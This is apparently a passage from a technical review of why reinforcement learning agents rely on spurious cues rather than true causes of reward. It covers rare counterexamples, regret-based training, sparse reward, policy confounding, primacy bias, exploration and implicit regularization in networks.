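Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the effect of rarity by varying $\alpha$ from 0.001% to 10% in three grid worlds. They also trained some agents with no distinguishing levels and others with only distinguishing levels. In the first world, cheese usually lay in the top left corner of a maze. In the second, it usually lay on a dish, and reaching either the cheese or the dish ended the episode. The third was a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing levels.

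| Environment | Correlated cue | Share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training worked |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | The corner | About 10% |
| Keys and chests | The keys | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | The dish | About 1% |
| CoinRun | The right-hand end | 2% helped greatly; nobody tested smaller nonzero shares |

Below these thresholds, the agents were still competent. They earned high returns in ordinary levels, and in the test levels they reliably reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. In the corner maze, ordinary training with a 1% share of counterexamples failed even though it included about 16,000 of them.

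The CoinRun figure comes from Langosco and colleagues, who placed the coin at random in some training levels. Moving it in 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent ran past the coin to the end, and moving it in more levels reduced this further. They also calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible, since an agent running right sometimes touches the coin by accident. Even the agent trained only on ordinary levels missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, so it did not ignore coins completely.

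Accidental rewards may also help explain why 2% was enough in CoinRun but not in the corner maze. A character that runs right passes close to many of the moved coins, so it sometimes collects one and receives the reward that would correct its behavior. A mouse heading for the corner probably passes cheese elsewhere in the maze less often. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two experiments also differ in their observations, training settings and measures of success.

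#### How the cue's availability changes the threshold

The threshold in the dish maze depended on how the experimenters encoded the dish. The agent observed a stack of grids, each marking the positions of one kind of object. The cheese appeared in one grid, but in the main experiment the dish appeared in six identical ones, which made it more available but no more predictive.

When the dish appeared in only one grid, agents were fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. Adding copies, while keeping the environment, reward and frequency of counterexamples the same, made ordinary training much more likely to produce agents that went for the dish. A threshold of 1% or 10% therefore depends on how easily the network can extract the cue, as the experiments on availability in classifiers would suggest.

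#### When the cue is only slightly wrong

Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese in regions from size 1 to size 16 around the corner of a maze, and their agent relied on location until the region was quite large. This could look like strong evidence that agents resist counterexamples. If the region is a square four cells wide and every cell is equally likely, the cheese lies outside the exact corner in 15 of 16 levels.

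However, an agent that relied on location may have lost little reward. It could head for the corner first and look for the cheese once it got close. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.999, a ten-step detour reduces the reward by only 1%. In that case, nearly every level is distinguishing in the strict sense, but the shortcut still loses little reward. Performance with the cheese anywhere in the maze improved as the region grew, as one would expect if larger regions made the detours longer.

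Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a variant that placed the cheese in the exact corner in most levels and somewhere in a surrounding square in the rest. With ordinary training, enlarging the square made little difference, and returns on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere stayed low at every size. Widening the region therefore seems to help only if enough training levels place the cheese in the added space.

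Episode length can also affect whether an agent sees counterexamples. In another grid world, Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting apples and penalized it for colliding with monsters. Shields earned no reward, but they destroyed any monster that hit the agent. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so collecting shields was usually sensible. An agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, so it gathered fewer apples. Episodes of 100 or 200 steps included the period without monsters, when shields were useless, and agents trained on these two lengths behaved almost identically.

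### Training on the levels where the agent loses most

If a shortcut survives because counterexamples are rare, showing the agent those counterexamples more often should remove it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with methods that select levels by regret, the best return possible in a level minus the agent's return. An agent that always runs to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there, and high regret when the cheese is elsewhere but within reach.

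In theory, this solves the problem. If the agent observes the whole level, one policy can be optimal in every level, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. If training finds a policy whose maximum regret over all possible levels is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum, its expected return is at most $\varepsilon$ below optimal on any mixture of levels. This holds however rare the levels that distinguish the shortcut from the true cause were in training. The guarantee assumes that the method can reach every level and that the reward is correct in each.

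The practical methods only approximate this. The simpler one, prioritized level replay, keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It repeatedly samples new levels from the usual generator, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores those with the highest regret. The agent then trains on stored levels. A second method, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of stored levels. In the main experiments, the edits could add walls or move the mouse's starting position, but they could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

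Both methods usually raised the share of distinguishing levels far above $\alpha$. In the corner maze, every regret-based method produced robust agents when $\alpha$ was 1%, a tenth of the share ordinary training needed. The most effective version combined ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best possible return. It produced robust agents in all three environments at every nonzero $\alpha$ tested.

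This is good evidence that rarity was part of the cause, because the agents had the same network, observations and reward as before and learned from the same number of steps. But choosing levels by regret may also change other things, such as how hard the mazes are. Training took about twice as long to run, because the program had to try out levels before choosing among them.

The methods failed in several informative ways:

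- **No counterexamples to find.** With $\alpha = 0$, neither selection nor the restricted edits could supply a distinguishing level. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese did prevent the shortcut, because it created the missing levels itself.
- **Very rare counterexamples.** Below some share, the less advanced methods met too few distinguishing levels to fill the store with them.
- **Wrong estimates of regret.** Outside simple mazes, nobody knows the best possible return. The practical estimate uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level. Suppose a level allows three chests, but the agent has never opened more than one there and usually opens one. The estimated regret is 0 when the true regret is 2. In keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

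Training on the levels where the agent earns the least, regardless of how much it could have earned, also failed in the corner maze. The mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the levels this method stored, compared with 18% of ordinary levels, and the agents did not learn even the ordinary task.

### What one reward at the end leaves open

Sparse reward also makes it hard to tell which actions earned it. In CoinRun, a successful episode produces a single reward of 10 after perhaps hundreds of actions. Langosco and colleagues used an advantage estimate that multiplies an action's credit for a later reward by 0.999 × 0.95 for each step between them. Before the critic has learned anything, the final action gets an advantage of 10. An action 13 steps earlier gets about 5, one 50 steps earlier gets 0.7, and one 100 steps earlier gets 0.05.

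The largest early updates therefore apply to the last few images before the coin. In ordinary levels these images probably show the wall as well, so the updates can't separate the coin from the wall. As the critic improves, it passes credit back to earlier actions, many of them taken when neither object is in view. These later updates favour moving right in general.

Late feedback can also correct the wrong actions. Suppose the coin lies halfway through a level, and the agent runs past it to the wall. If the critic predicts a reward at the wall, its estimate falls only after the agent gets there and receives none. Most of the correction then applies to what the agent did beside the wall. If the agent passed the coin 100 steps earlier, only about 0.5% of the correction reaches the action that caused the failure.

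Rewarding each step toward the coin would fix this second problem, because the reward would turn negative as soon as the agent ran past the coin. It would not fix the first, because in ordinary levels a step toward the coin is also a step toward the wall. A denser reward would strengthen both responses more often, and the agent would still need counterexamples to separate them.

Theory also gives some reason to doubt that late reward is the main obstacle to learning. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, analyse an agent that chooses a sequence of velocities and earns most of its reward for ending near a target. They separate "temporal" sparsity, where reward comes only after the whole sequence, from "spatial" sparsity, where few actions earn much reward. In the simplest case, if the agent's usual endpoint starts at a distance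 $d$ from the target, measured in units of the target's effective size, the time needed to learn is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{e^{d^2/2}}{d^2}$$

Increasing $d$ from 3 to 4 makes learning about 19 times slower. The number of steps in the sequence doesn't appear in the formula. Late reward only adds a shorter second phase, in which the agent, having learned to reach the target, straightens its path.

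For an agent that has learned a shortcut, a coin far from its usual route is like a distant target, because few of the action sequences it tries will reach it. Vastola and Rajan also find that highly variable conditions can speed up learning by creating an implicit curriculum. Scattered coins might have a similar effect if the agent first collected those near its route, but their model has no images or competing cues, so it can't test this. The model also averages over so many episodes that random variation in the updates disappears. That variation is one of the main reasons late reward is hard to learn from in practice, so the model probably understates the difficulty.

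In robot tests with altered spatial arrangements, *SA-VLA* (2026) found that dense rewards, which give frequent feedback, made training faster and steadier than sparse ones. It attributes the difference partly to noisy updates under sparse reward. The results show better learning in changed scenes, but they don't show less reliance on shortcuts, because the experiment did not pair a cue with a cause and then separate them.

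### Why a denser proxy may come first

Sparse reward could favour cues that the agent encounters more often than the reward itself. Langosco and colleagues suggest this as one reason their agent learned to collect keys, since it picked up keys more often than it opened chests. They compare this to evolution, which selects for having descendants but has produced humans who care more about food and love.

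Picking up a key earned no direct reward, but the critic's value estimates can still reinforce it. Suppose opening a chest gives a reward of 1 and the critic has learned that each key usually leads to an opened chest. When the agent picks up a key, the critic's estimate might rise from 2 to 3. Ignoring discounting, that action immediately gets an advantage of +1. The agent can therefore learn to collect keys before it has learned an efficient route to the chests. The critic's estimate is right in training, where keys are scarce. When there are twice as many keys as chests, half the keys are useless, but the agent's learned response to keys remains.

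This account is plausible, but no experiment has tested it in isolation. Agents need keys to open chests, so keys differ from the wall in CoinRun in more than how often they appear. A fair test would vary how often the agent encounters a proxy while keeping the proxy's appearance and how well it predicts reward fixed.

*From Sparse to Dense* (2025) indirectly supports the idea that early, frequent feedback has lasting effects. It compares agents that switched between sparse and dense reward during training. Those that began with dense reward changed little after the switch to sparse reward, which the study attributes to a bias left by the first phase. The agents were not choosing between a visual cue and the true cause of reward, so the result concerns only how persistent early learning is.

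Agents can learn shortcuts even when reward is dense. In Sonic, the agent earned reward for almost any movement to the right, yet it still appears to have relied on the timer and the clouds. A reward at every step strengthens the agent's reliance on any feature that predicts the next good action, and within a familiar Sonic level the timer predicts it well.

The density of reward may affect how much agents rely on cues, but nobody repeated the Sonic experiment with a single reward at the end of each level, so the size of any effect is unknown. CoinRun and Sonic differ greatly in how often they give reward, yet agents relied on cues in both games, and in both the cue was reliable in the training levels.

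### A test with language models and tools

The same questions arise in tasks without visual input. *Spurious Tool Use* trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 500 factual questions, which usually called for a web search, and 500 mathematics questions, which usually called for Python. The model earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In each run, the experimenters added one irrelevant cue to all the factual questions, then tested the trained model on mathematics questions with and without the cue.

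A line naming a made-up web index as the question's source had the largest effect. On a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the share of search calls from 0.9% to 40.1%, or 39.2 percentage points. On harder problems, the increase was 19.9 points. A "reference" tag and an instruction about answer format had smaller effects, between 7.7 and 21.7 points.

Cues associated with programming had no comparable effect when the experimenters attached them to the mathematics questions. Python calls rose by at most about 5 points on factual questions that carried the cue, and they rose by a similar amount in models trained without any cue. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%.

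The policy gradient suggests why it matters whether a tool call improves the result. If searching makes a correct answer more likely, search calls have a positive advantage, and the update strengthens the response to everything in the prompt, including the cue. If calling Python doesn't improve the result, Python calls have little advantage, and the update does little to strengthen the response to the cue. An agent may therefore have to become competent before it can learn a shortcut.

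Competence wasn't enough, however. When the experimenters attached the programming cues to the factual questions, which the model did learn to answer, search calls on mathematics rose by at most 3.5 points. The cue's meaning evidently mattered too. The model probably already associated "web index" with searching from the text it was trained on earlier, which would have made that cue easier to use as a signal to search. Each condition had only one training run, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

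The study also varied how reliably the cue went with searching, using the formatting instruction as the cue:

| Share of cued training examples that called for a search | Extra searches on harder mathematics | Extra searches on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

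The shortcut survived when 20% of the cued examples were counterexamples and disappeared at 30%. This threshold is higher than in the mazes, but the settings differ in two important ways. Training was very short, with 30 updates on 64 questions each, so the model met few counterexamples. Following the shortcut on a counterexample could also lose little reward, because a model can search needlessly, ignore the result and still answer correctly. With the web-index line, the search rate was 39 points higher but accuracy was only 1.4 points lower. With the formatting instruction, accuracy was 8.6 points lower on the harder problems, although it was already 3.6 points lower before training.

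Penalizing unnecessary searches removed the effect. The experimenters used a second language model to judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each one that wasn't. The search rate on cued mathematics questions then fell to between 0% and 0.3%, and accuracy on those questions did not fall.

The reason this worked is less clear. No mathematics question carried the cue during training in these runs, so the penalty never directly punished the mistake that the test measured. It may have acted through cued factual questions that the judge classified as answerable without searching, which would have made them counterexamples. It may also have taught the model to search less in general. The results with the penalty cover only mathematics, where not searching is always right, so they don't show whether the model still searched when a factual question required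 it.

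## Correlations created by the agent's own behaviour

A reinforcement learning agent's actions affect which images it trains on, whereas a classifier trains on a fixed set. When the agent's policy changes, it visits different places, and the correlations in what it observes change too. A cue can therefore become reliable during training even though no designer built the correlation into the levels.

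### Policy confounding in a small maze

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding and demonstrate it in a grid world named Frozen T-Maze. The agent first sees a green or purple signal, then has to cross the maze to the goal of the same colour. Reaching that goal gives a reward of 1, reaching the other gives −1, and every step gives −0.1. The agent always observes its location but sees the signal only at the start. Its network also receives past observations, so it can still use the signal later.

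An agent that moved at random would need the signal to choose the right goal. A trained agent goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then takes the shortest route. As long as the two routes don't overlap, the agent's location indicates which signal it saw, so it no longer needs to remember the signal.

The experimenters put ice in the middle of the maze to push trained agents off these routes. The ice made the agents slip between the upper and lower paths, so an agent that had seen green could end up on the path it normally took after purple. Average returns fell, even though the agents could have taken the same detours in the ordinary maze.

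The more consistently the agent behaves, the less reason it has to remember the signal. Suppose the two signals are equally common and the agent takes the matching path with probability $q$. A share $q$ of its visits to the upper path then follow a green signal. If it always heads for the green goal from there, its average reward is $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$, ignoring step penalties, compared with 1 if it remembers the signal. Forgetting the signal therefore lowers its average reward by 1 per episode at $q = 0.5$, but by only 0.02 at $q = 0.99$, because the agent's own consistency has made location a 99% reliable cue.

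The formal definition has four steps:

1. A representation $\Phi(s)$ is the part of the agent's history $s$ that its network uses, such as the current location.
2. A representation is Markov if it determines the reward for each action, and the probabilities of the next representation, in every state of the environment. In the maze, this takes both the signal and the location.
3. A representation is $\pi$-Markov if it does the same in the states that policy $\pi$ visits, for the actions that $\pi$ takes. For the trained agent, location alone is enough after the first step.
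4. The policy confounds the representation if, for some state and action,

$$R^\pi(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^\pi(\text{do}(\Phi(s)), a)$$

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of the next representation.

The left side is the reward in the states the policy visits that share this representation. The "do" on the right means setting the representation by intervention and considering every state that matches it, whether or not the policy visits it. If $\Phi$ is the agent's location and the agent is at the green goal, the left side is $+1$, because the trained agent goes there only after a green signal. The right side can be $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the signal.

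Suau and colleagues also checked whether the agents had stopped using the signal by swapping its colour in the stored observations and measuring how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap had a strong effect in the top right cell. By 100,000 steps that effect had disappeared, while the effect at the start of the maze had grown. The agents had learned to use the true cause near the goal and then stopped using it. In gradient starvation, by contrast, the cue keeps a network from learning the true cause in the first place.

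The timer in *Sonic* is an example of policy confounding, because it tracks the agent's position only while the agent repeats much the same actions. In CoinRun, the level generator puts the coin beside the wall whatever the agent does, so that correlation isn't policy confounding.

### Which algorithms keep the true cause

The same experiments compared PPO and DQN. PPO is a policy-gradient method that trains only on data from the current policy. DQN learns the value of each action from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, so it trains on data from many earlier policies. In three grid worlds, PPO's returns off the usual route rose at first, then fell as the agents settled on one path. DQN kept performing optimally there long after it had settled.

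DQN's advantage depended on old data. When the experimenters cut its replay buffer from 100,000 steps to 10,000, its performance on the ice also declined. Keeping 10% of its actions random prevented the decline even with the small buffer. PPO also maintained its performance on the ice when random actions replaced 20% of its chosen actions during training.

Random actions were not enough in Key2Door, where the agent has to fetch a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. Training episodes start near the key, so an agent usually has the key by the time it reaches the door. In the test, the agent starts beside the door without the key. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) calculated how often agents of different skill hold the key when they stand at the door. He also calculated the advantage of moving right from there, assuming a critic that uses only the agent's location.

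| Chance of the best action at each step | Chance of holding the key at the door | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

Even an agent that moves at random holds the key 83% of the time, because of where episodes start. Training raises this to almost 100%.

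The last two columns led Suau to revise the earlier explanation of PPO's failure. Some policy-gradient methods weight each action by its return instead of its advantage. Moving right then gets a weight of 1 with the key and 0 without it, however skilled the agent is. A small batch may contain only visits with the key, and each one strengthens moving right at that location. The rare mistake without the key produces no update. With advantages, a routine success produces almost no update, and the mistake produces a large correction. The two methods have the same expected gradient, so the difference matters only because real batches are small.

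Most versions of PPO rescale advantages within each batch to a standard size, which enlarges the tiny advantages of routine successes. In Key2Door, PPO performed well from the new starting position without this rescaling and poorly with it. Learning from current data therefore does not by itself explain the failure.

The reweighting may not be the whole explanation either. In Frozen T-Maze, agents trained on advantages kept taking varied routes, while those trained on returns settled on one path per signal. Varied routes would also keep location from becoming a reliable cue. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments because all three grid worlds were designed to expose policy confounding.

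Some theorists argue that confounding poses little risk to agents that learn from their own actions. According to *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024), this is because no unobserved factor influences both the agent's exploratory actions and its rewards. *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* makes this depend on whether the learner observes everything that the policy collecting the data used. The agent in Frozen T-Maze meets this condition, but once its network ignores the signal, the network no longer uses the information that determined its route, so the signal acts like an unobserved confounder. Policy confounding is compatible with the theorists' argument because it concerns the information an agent's network keeps, while their argument concerns the information the agent receives.

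### How early success shapes later data

An agent's behaviour also determines how much it can learn about each situation. When it succeeds in one situation, it collects more useful data there, which leads to more success. Schaul and colleagues attribute the learning plateaus of ray interference to this loop combined with interference between situations.

In their example with two situations, the slowest point of learning comes when the two success rates add up to 1. Total progress there is proportional to

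$$2J_1^2(1-J_1)^2$$

where $J_1$ is the success rate in the first situation. If both rates are 50%, this is 0.125. If one is 99% and the other 1%, it is about 0.0002, or some 640 times slower. With eight situations, the agent typically learned the later ones one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

The plateaus disappeared when each situation had its own network, which removed the interference. They also disappeared when the agent chose its actions uniformly at random, which broke the loop.

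Every situation in this example came up equally often. In a game, an agent probably spends more time where it already earns reward, which strengthens the loop. Suppose an agent could see a displaced coin only from a platform it visits in 1% of episodes, and went for the coin from there 5% of the time. The learning signal per episode would be $0.01 \times 0.05 \times 0.95$, or about 0.0005. A choice the agent faces in every episode and gets right half the time has a signal of 0.25, about 500 times as large.

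Newer evidence for the loop comes from language models trained on mathematics problems, with a reward when a program confirms the answer. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) found that average accuracy rose steadily during this training, but the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell below its starting level after about 300 steps. These measures can diverge because a drop in the success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 0.1% barely changes average accuracy, but reduces the chance of solving that problem within 256 attempts from 92% to 23%.

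The researchers attribute the loss to training on the model's own answers, which mostly reinforces solutions that are already likely, and to interference, where learning some problems makes the model worse at others. Training only on problems with low success rates, with an added penalty to preserve earlier behaviour, reversed the decline. However, the experiment measured the range of problems a model can solve and did not pair a cue with a true cause, so it does not directly test whether agents learn the cue instead.

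### Overfitting to early experience

Early learning can also make an agent worse at learning from good data. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) define primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experiences in a way that damages later learning. In an extreme test, they updated an agent 100,000 times on its first 100 steps of experience with a simulated four-legged robot. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further steps of ordinary training.

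A second experiment tested whether the data or the learning was at fault. An agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly. When the researchers gave its stored experience to a new agent with random weights, the new agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance, so the first agent had collected adequate data but could not learn from it.

A possible remedy is to reset some or all of the network periodically while keeping the stored experience. On a set of simulated control tasks, resets raised the average score (excluding the best and worst quarters of runs) from 501 to 656 for agents that received measurements of the body's position and motion, and from 569 to 762 for agents that received images. Erasing the stored experience as well greatly harmed performance.

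Researchers still disagree about the cause. Suau and colleagues suggest that policy confounding contributes, because data from one early policy may contain correlations that later policies would break. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that later work has focused less on early overfitting and more on measurable changes in the network, such as units that stop responding and weights that grow too large. A network with many unresponsive units would have trouble learning any new feature, whether it is a visual cue or the true cause of reward.

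Recent studies find similar effects in language models. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) reports that overfitting to a single early batch harms later learning, partly because the model then generates worse training data. Larger models may be less affected, however. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), unhelpful early data impaired later learning in small models but made almost no difference in sufficiently large ones.

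Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tested the effect while fully controlling what a network was trained on first. They trained it to classify handwritten digits, using a set in which, by their formula, the most common digit made up about 41% of the examples and the rarest less than 3%. They then used reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for each correct answer. This reduced the number of test images the network could solve within a given number of attempts, but not for a network that began reinforcement learning from random weights.

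Training mainly on the rare digits helped at first, but the network eventually forgot the common ones. The more uneven the original training data were, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits. An agent that first encounters rare counterexamples after learning a shortcut might be similarly slow to learn from them, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Exploration as a remedy

If a narrow routine creates a correlation, more varied behaviour should break it. In *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that many algorithms mistake correlations for causes when they explore too little, including some that are mathematically guaranteed to behave near-optimally on all but a limited number of steps. Such a guarantee concerns reward in the training environment, where relying on a shortcut may not reduce reward.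 Their method, which chooses actions that test causal hypotheses, avoided causal confusion better than existing methods.

Exploration can improve generalization even without a neural network. In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) trained agents on a 5-by-5 grid, always starting from the same corner, and tested them from another corner. The agents stored a separate value for every cell and action, so they used no visual features. Agents that explored by taking occasional random actions often failed from the new corner, while those that sought out rarely tried actions reliably found the best route. Some failures off the usual route therefore result from lack of experience rather than reliance on a cue.

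*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that starts at one of the four ends of a cross and has to move to the centre. Each starting position has its own background colour, which stays the same throughout the episode. An agent that always goes straight to the centre sees only four combinations of position and colour, so the colour cue predicts the right action perfectly. If the agent also moves from one end to the next, it can see all 16 combinations, and colour then predicts the right action no better than chance.

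Agents trained with ordinary PPO solved all four training levels but failed when the background had a new colour. Explore-Go begins each episode with a random number of exploratory steps and trains the agent only on the steps that follow. Agents trained this way performed much better with the new colour.

More exploration is not always better, though. In a larger maze of four rooms, another method explored more of the maze than Explore-Go but did worse in new mazes. Its estimates of future reward were less accurate, probably because it often visited places without learning how much reward its own policy would get from there. Exploration can also fade, as in *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where an agent with a bonus for visiting new places explored widely at first but soon kept to the shortest path.

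### When cue and cause coincide in every reachable state

Weltevrede and colleagues call a state reachable if some policy has a nonzero chance of encountering it in training. Suppose the cross had a different rule, and whenever the agent moved to another end, the background changed to that end's fixed colour. Only four combinations of position and colour would then be reachable, so colour would still predict the right action perfectly however much the agent explored.

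If the cue and the cause match in every state the agent can reach, exploration cannot distinguish a policy that follows the cue from one that follows the cause. A novelty bonus or a deliberate causal test changes only how often the agent visits each reachable state, and the two policies act identically in all of them. The earlier argument about equal return therefore applies however the agent explores.

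The same holds for an ideal reasoner comparing the hypothesis that reward depends on the cause with the hypothesis that it depends on the cue. Any experience the agent could collect is equally probable under both, so by Bayes' rule their relative odds stay the same however long the agent trains.

Ordinary CoinRun comes close to this case, because no action moves the coin away from the wall. An agent might be able to touch the wall above the coin and receive nothing, which would show that touching the wall doesn't earn the reward. But it could drop onto the coin moments later, so a policy of running to the wall would lose almost no reward. Exploration cannot produce a level with the coin in the middle instead of at the end.

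Wider exploration could still affect which feature the agent learns, because it changes how often the network sees the coin and the wall, and at what distance. That might make either feature easier to extract, but nothing in the rewards would favour the coin. To give the agent evidence that the coin is the cause of reward, someone has to change the levels themselves, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in 2% of them.

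## Overparameterization and implicit regularization: when larger networks reduce reliance on cues

When several policies earn the highest return in training, the network can affect which one the agent learns. A network is overparameterized if it has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data. Larger networks often do better on new levels, even though they have more capacity to memorize irrelevant detail, such as the clouds in each *Sonic* level. A common explanation is implicit regularization, in which the optimizer and the architecture make some solutions more likely than others without any explicit penalty in the training objective.

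### The solution with the smallest norm

Linear regression gives a simple example. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its only training example has inputs $(1, 2)$ and a target of 1. Any weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$ fit the example exactly, including $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5)$. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so $w_2$ always changes twice as much as $w_1$. Training that starts at $(0, 0)$ therefore ends at $(0.2, 0.4)$.

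This is the exact solution with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The squares sum to 0.2 here, compared with 1 for $(1, 0)$ and 0.25 for $(0, 0.5)$.

The same holds for any number of inputs and examples. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so weights that start at zero are always a combination of those inputs. Any other exact solution adds a component at right angles to every training input, which increases the norm without changing the training predictions.

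If the first input is the true cause and the second is a correlated cue, the cue supplies $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$ of the output. The model relies mostly on the cue because it is the stronger input, so the same weight on it contributes more to the output.

### How more levels reduce the cue's share

Now suppose there are $n$ training levels, each with a target of 1. The cause has strength $a$ and looks the same in every level. Each level also has a cue of strength $b$ in its own direction, as if every level had a different background.

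The smallest-norm solution is a combination of the $n$ training inputs and, by symmetry, includes the same amount $\alpha$ of each. All $n$ inputs contain the cause, so its weight is $n\alpha a$. Only one input contains any given cue, so each cue's weight is $\alpha b$. The output in a training level is then

$$\alpha\,(na^2 + b^2) = 1$$

and the cue's share of it is

$$\frac{b^2}{na^2 + b^2}$$

If the cue is identical in every level, adding levels only repeats the same example, and the cue's share stays at $b^2/(a^2+b^2)$. The table lists the cue's share when the cue is twice as strong as the cause.

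| Training levels | Different cue in each level | Same cue in every level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 29% | 80% |
| 100 | 4% | 80% |

An unfamiliar cue has zero weight, so in a new level the model produces only the cause's part of the output, which is 20% of the target after training on one level and 96% after training on 100 levels. When $a = b$, the cue's share is $1/(n+1)$, as in the one-step control problem that Song and colleagues solved.

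The number of levels affects which model has the smaller norm. A model that uses only the cause needs a squared weight of $1/a^2$, however many levels there are. A model that uses only the cues needs a separate weight for each cue, and the squares of these weights add up to $n/b^2$. With $b = 2a$, the model that uses only the cues has a smaller squared norm when there are fewer than four levels and a larger one when there are more than four.

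The calculation is an illustration, not a model of a real agent. It assumes a linear model, squared error, weights that start at zero, training until the fit is exact, and cues of equal strength at right angles to one another. Real backgrounds overlap, so their share would probably lie between the two columns.

The calculation explains how a model with many possible solutions can still come to rely on the cause. But because the formula doesn't include the number of parameters, it doesn't explain why a larger network should do so more than a smaller one.

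### Why policy gradients can find a different solution

The smallest-norm result depends on a fixed set of training inputs, but an agent's inputs change as its policy changes. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) proves that policy gradients do not always minimize the norm in that case.

In one linear control problem with several steps, the best action sends the state straight to zero. Training uses only some of the possible starting states, so many controllers are optimal in training but behave differently when started from other states. The smallest-norm controller does nothing in states orthogonal to the training starting states.

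Policy gradients can do better because early controllers are unskilled. They fail to send the state to zero, so the state moves on in other directions, and the gradient improves the controller there too. Razin and colleagues construct a system whose state has $D$ coordinates and cycles through them when nothing controls it. They train from one starting state, with episodes of $H$ steps. On states at right angles to that start, the trained controller's error, as a share of the smallest-norm controller's, is at most

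$$\frac{4(D-1)^2}{(H+D)^2}$$

With five coordinates, this is 64% for 5-step episodes, 10% for 20 steps and 0.6% for 100. In another system, where the state stays where it is unless controlled, training never visits new directions, so the controller learns nothing about them.

How well the controller extrapolates therefore depends on which states it reached early on. Experiments with nonlinear systems and neural networks agreed with this, but they tested unfamiliar starting states rather than misleading cues.

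### Depth and width in control tasks

Song and colleagues tested whether the network's size matters by changing the architecture while keeping the training settings fixed. Their first test used linear control with 100 relevant inputs and 1,000 irrelevant ones generated by the level-specific function $g_\theta$. They replaced the single matrix of policy weights with a product of several matrices. The extra layers didn't allow any new policies, because a product of matrices is itself a matrix, but they still narrowed the performance gap between training levels and new ones. Widening a two-layer policy also narrowed the gap.

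Because the experiment used exact gradients, sampling noise can't explain the improvement. The extra layers must have changed the path gradient descent took through the parameters. The combined weights also had smaller norms, which is consistent with a bias toward low-norm solutions.

The results were more mixed in Gym, a collection of standard control tasks. The agents trained on 10 levels with 30 relevant and 100 irrelevant inputs. Adding layers to tanh networks helped in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, and widening ReLU networks helped in Swimmer. But stacking tanh layers can make gradients vanish, and in HalfCheetah it led to poor performance even in training.

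Larger fully connected networks also scored better in CoinRun, on images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. These agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels, so they had little chance to memorize any one level. The gain may therefore reflect better learning of the game rather than less reliance on level-specific cues.

Size alone was a poor predictor of performance on new levels when Song and colleagues trained image-classification networks on 100 CoinRun levels. Most networks collected the full reward of 10 in training. On new levels, ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers scored 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5, so tripling the depth did not raise the score. MobileNet, which was designed to be small, also scored 5.5, and the best network, Inception-ResNet, scored 6.5.

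### What the networks could memorize

In a separate test, Song and colleagues hid the relevant part of the observation completely. The agent saw only an image computed from the state by a random function that differed between levels. A policy could succeed only by memorizing how each training level encoded the state.

| Network | Parameters | Levels it could memorize | Levels it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
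| NatureCNN | 600,000 | 30 | 50 |
| IMPALA | 622,000 | 2 | 5 |
| IMPALA-LARGE | 823,000 | none reported | 2 |

The largest of the three networks memorized the least. It also generalized best, both in CoinRun and in control tasks with synthetic images, and NatureCNN generalized worst. But NatureCNN and IMPALA differ in size by less than 4%, so the number of parameters can't explain why one memorized 30 levels and the other only a few. Song and colleagues suggest that residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, act as an implicit regularizer.

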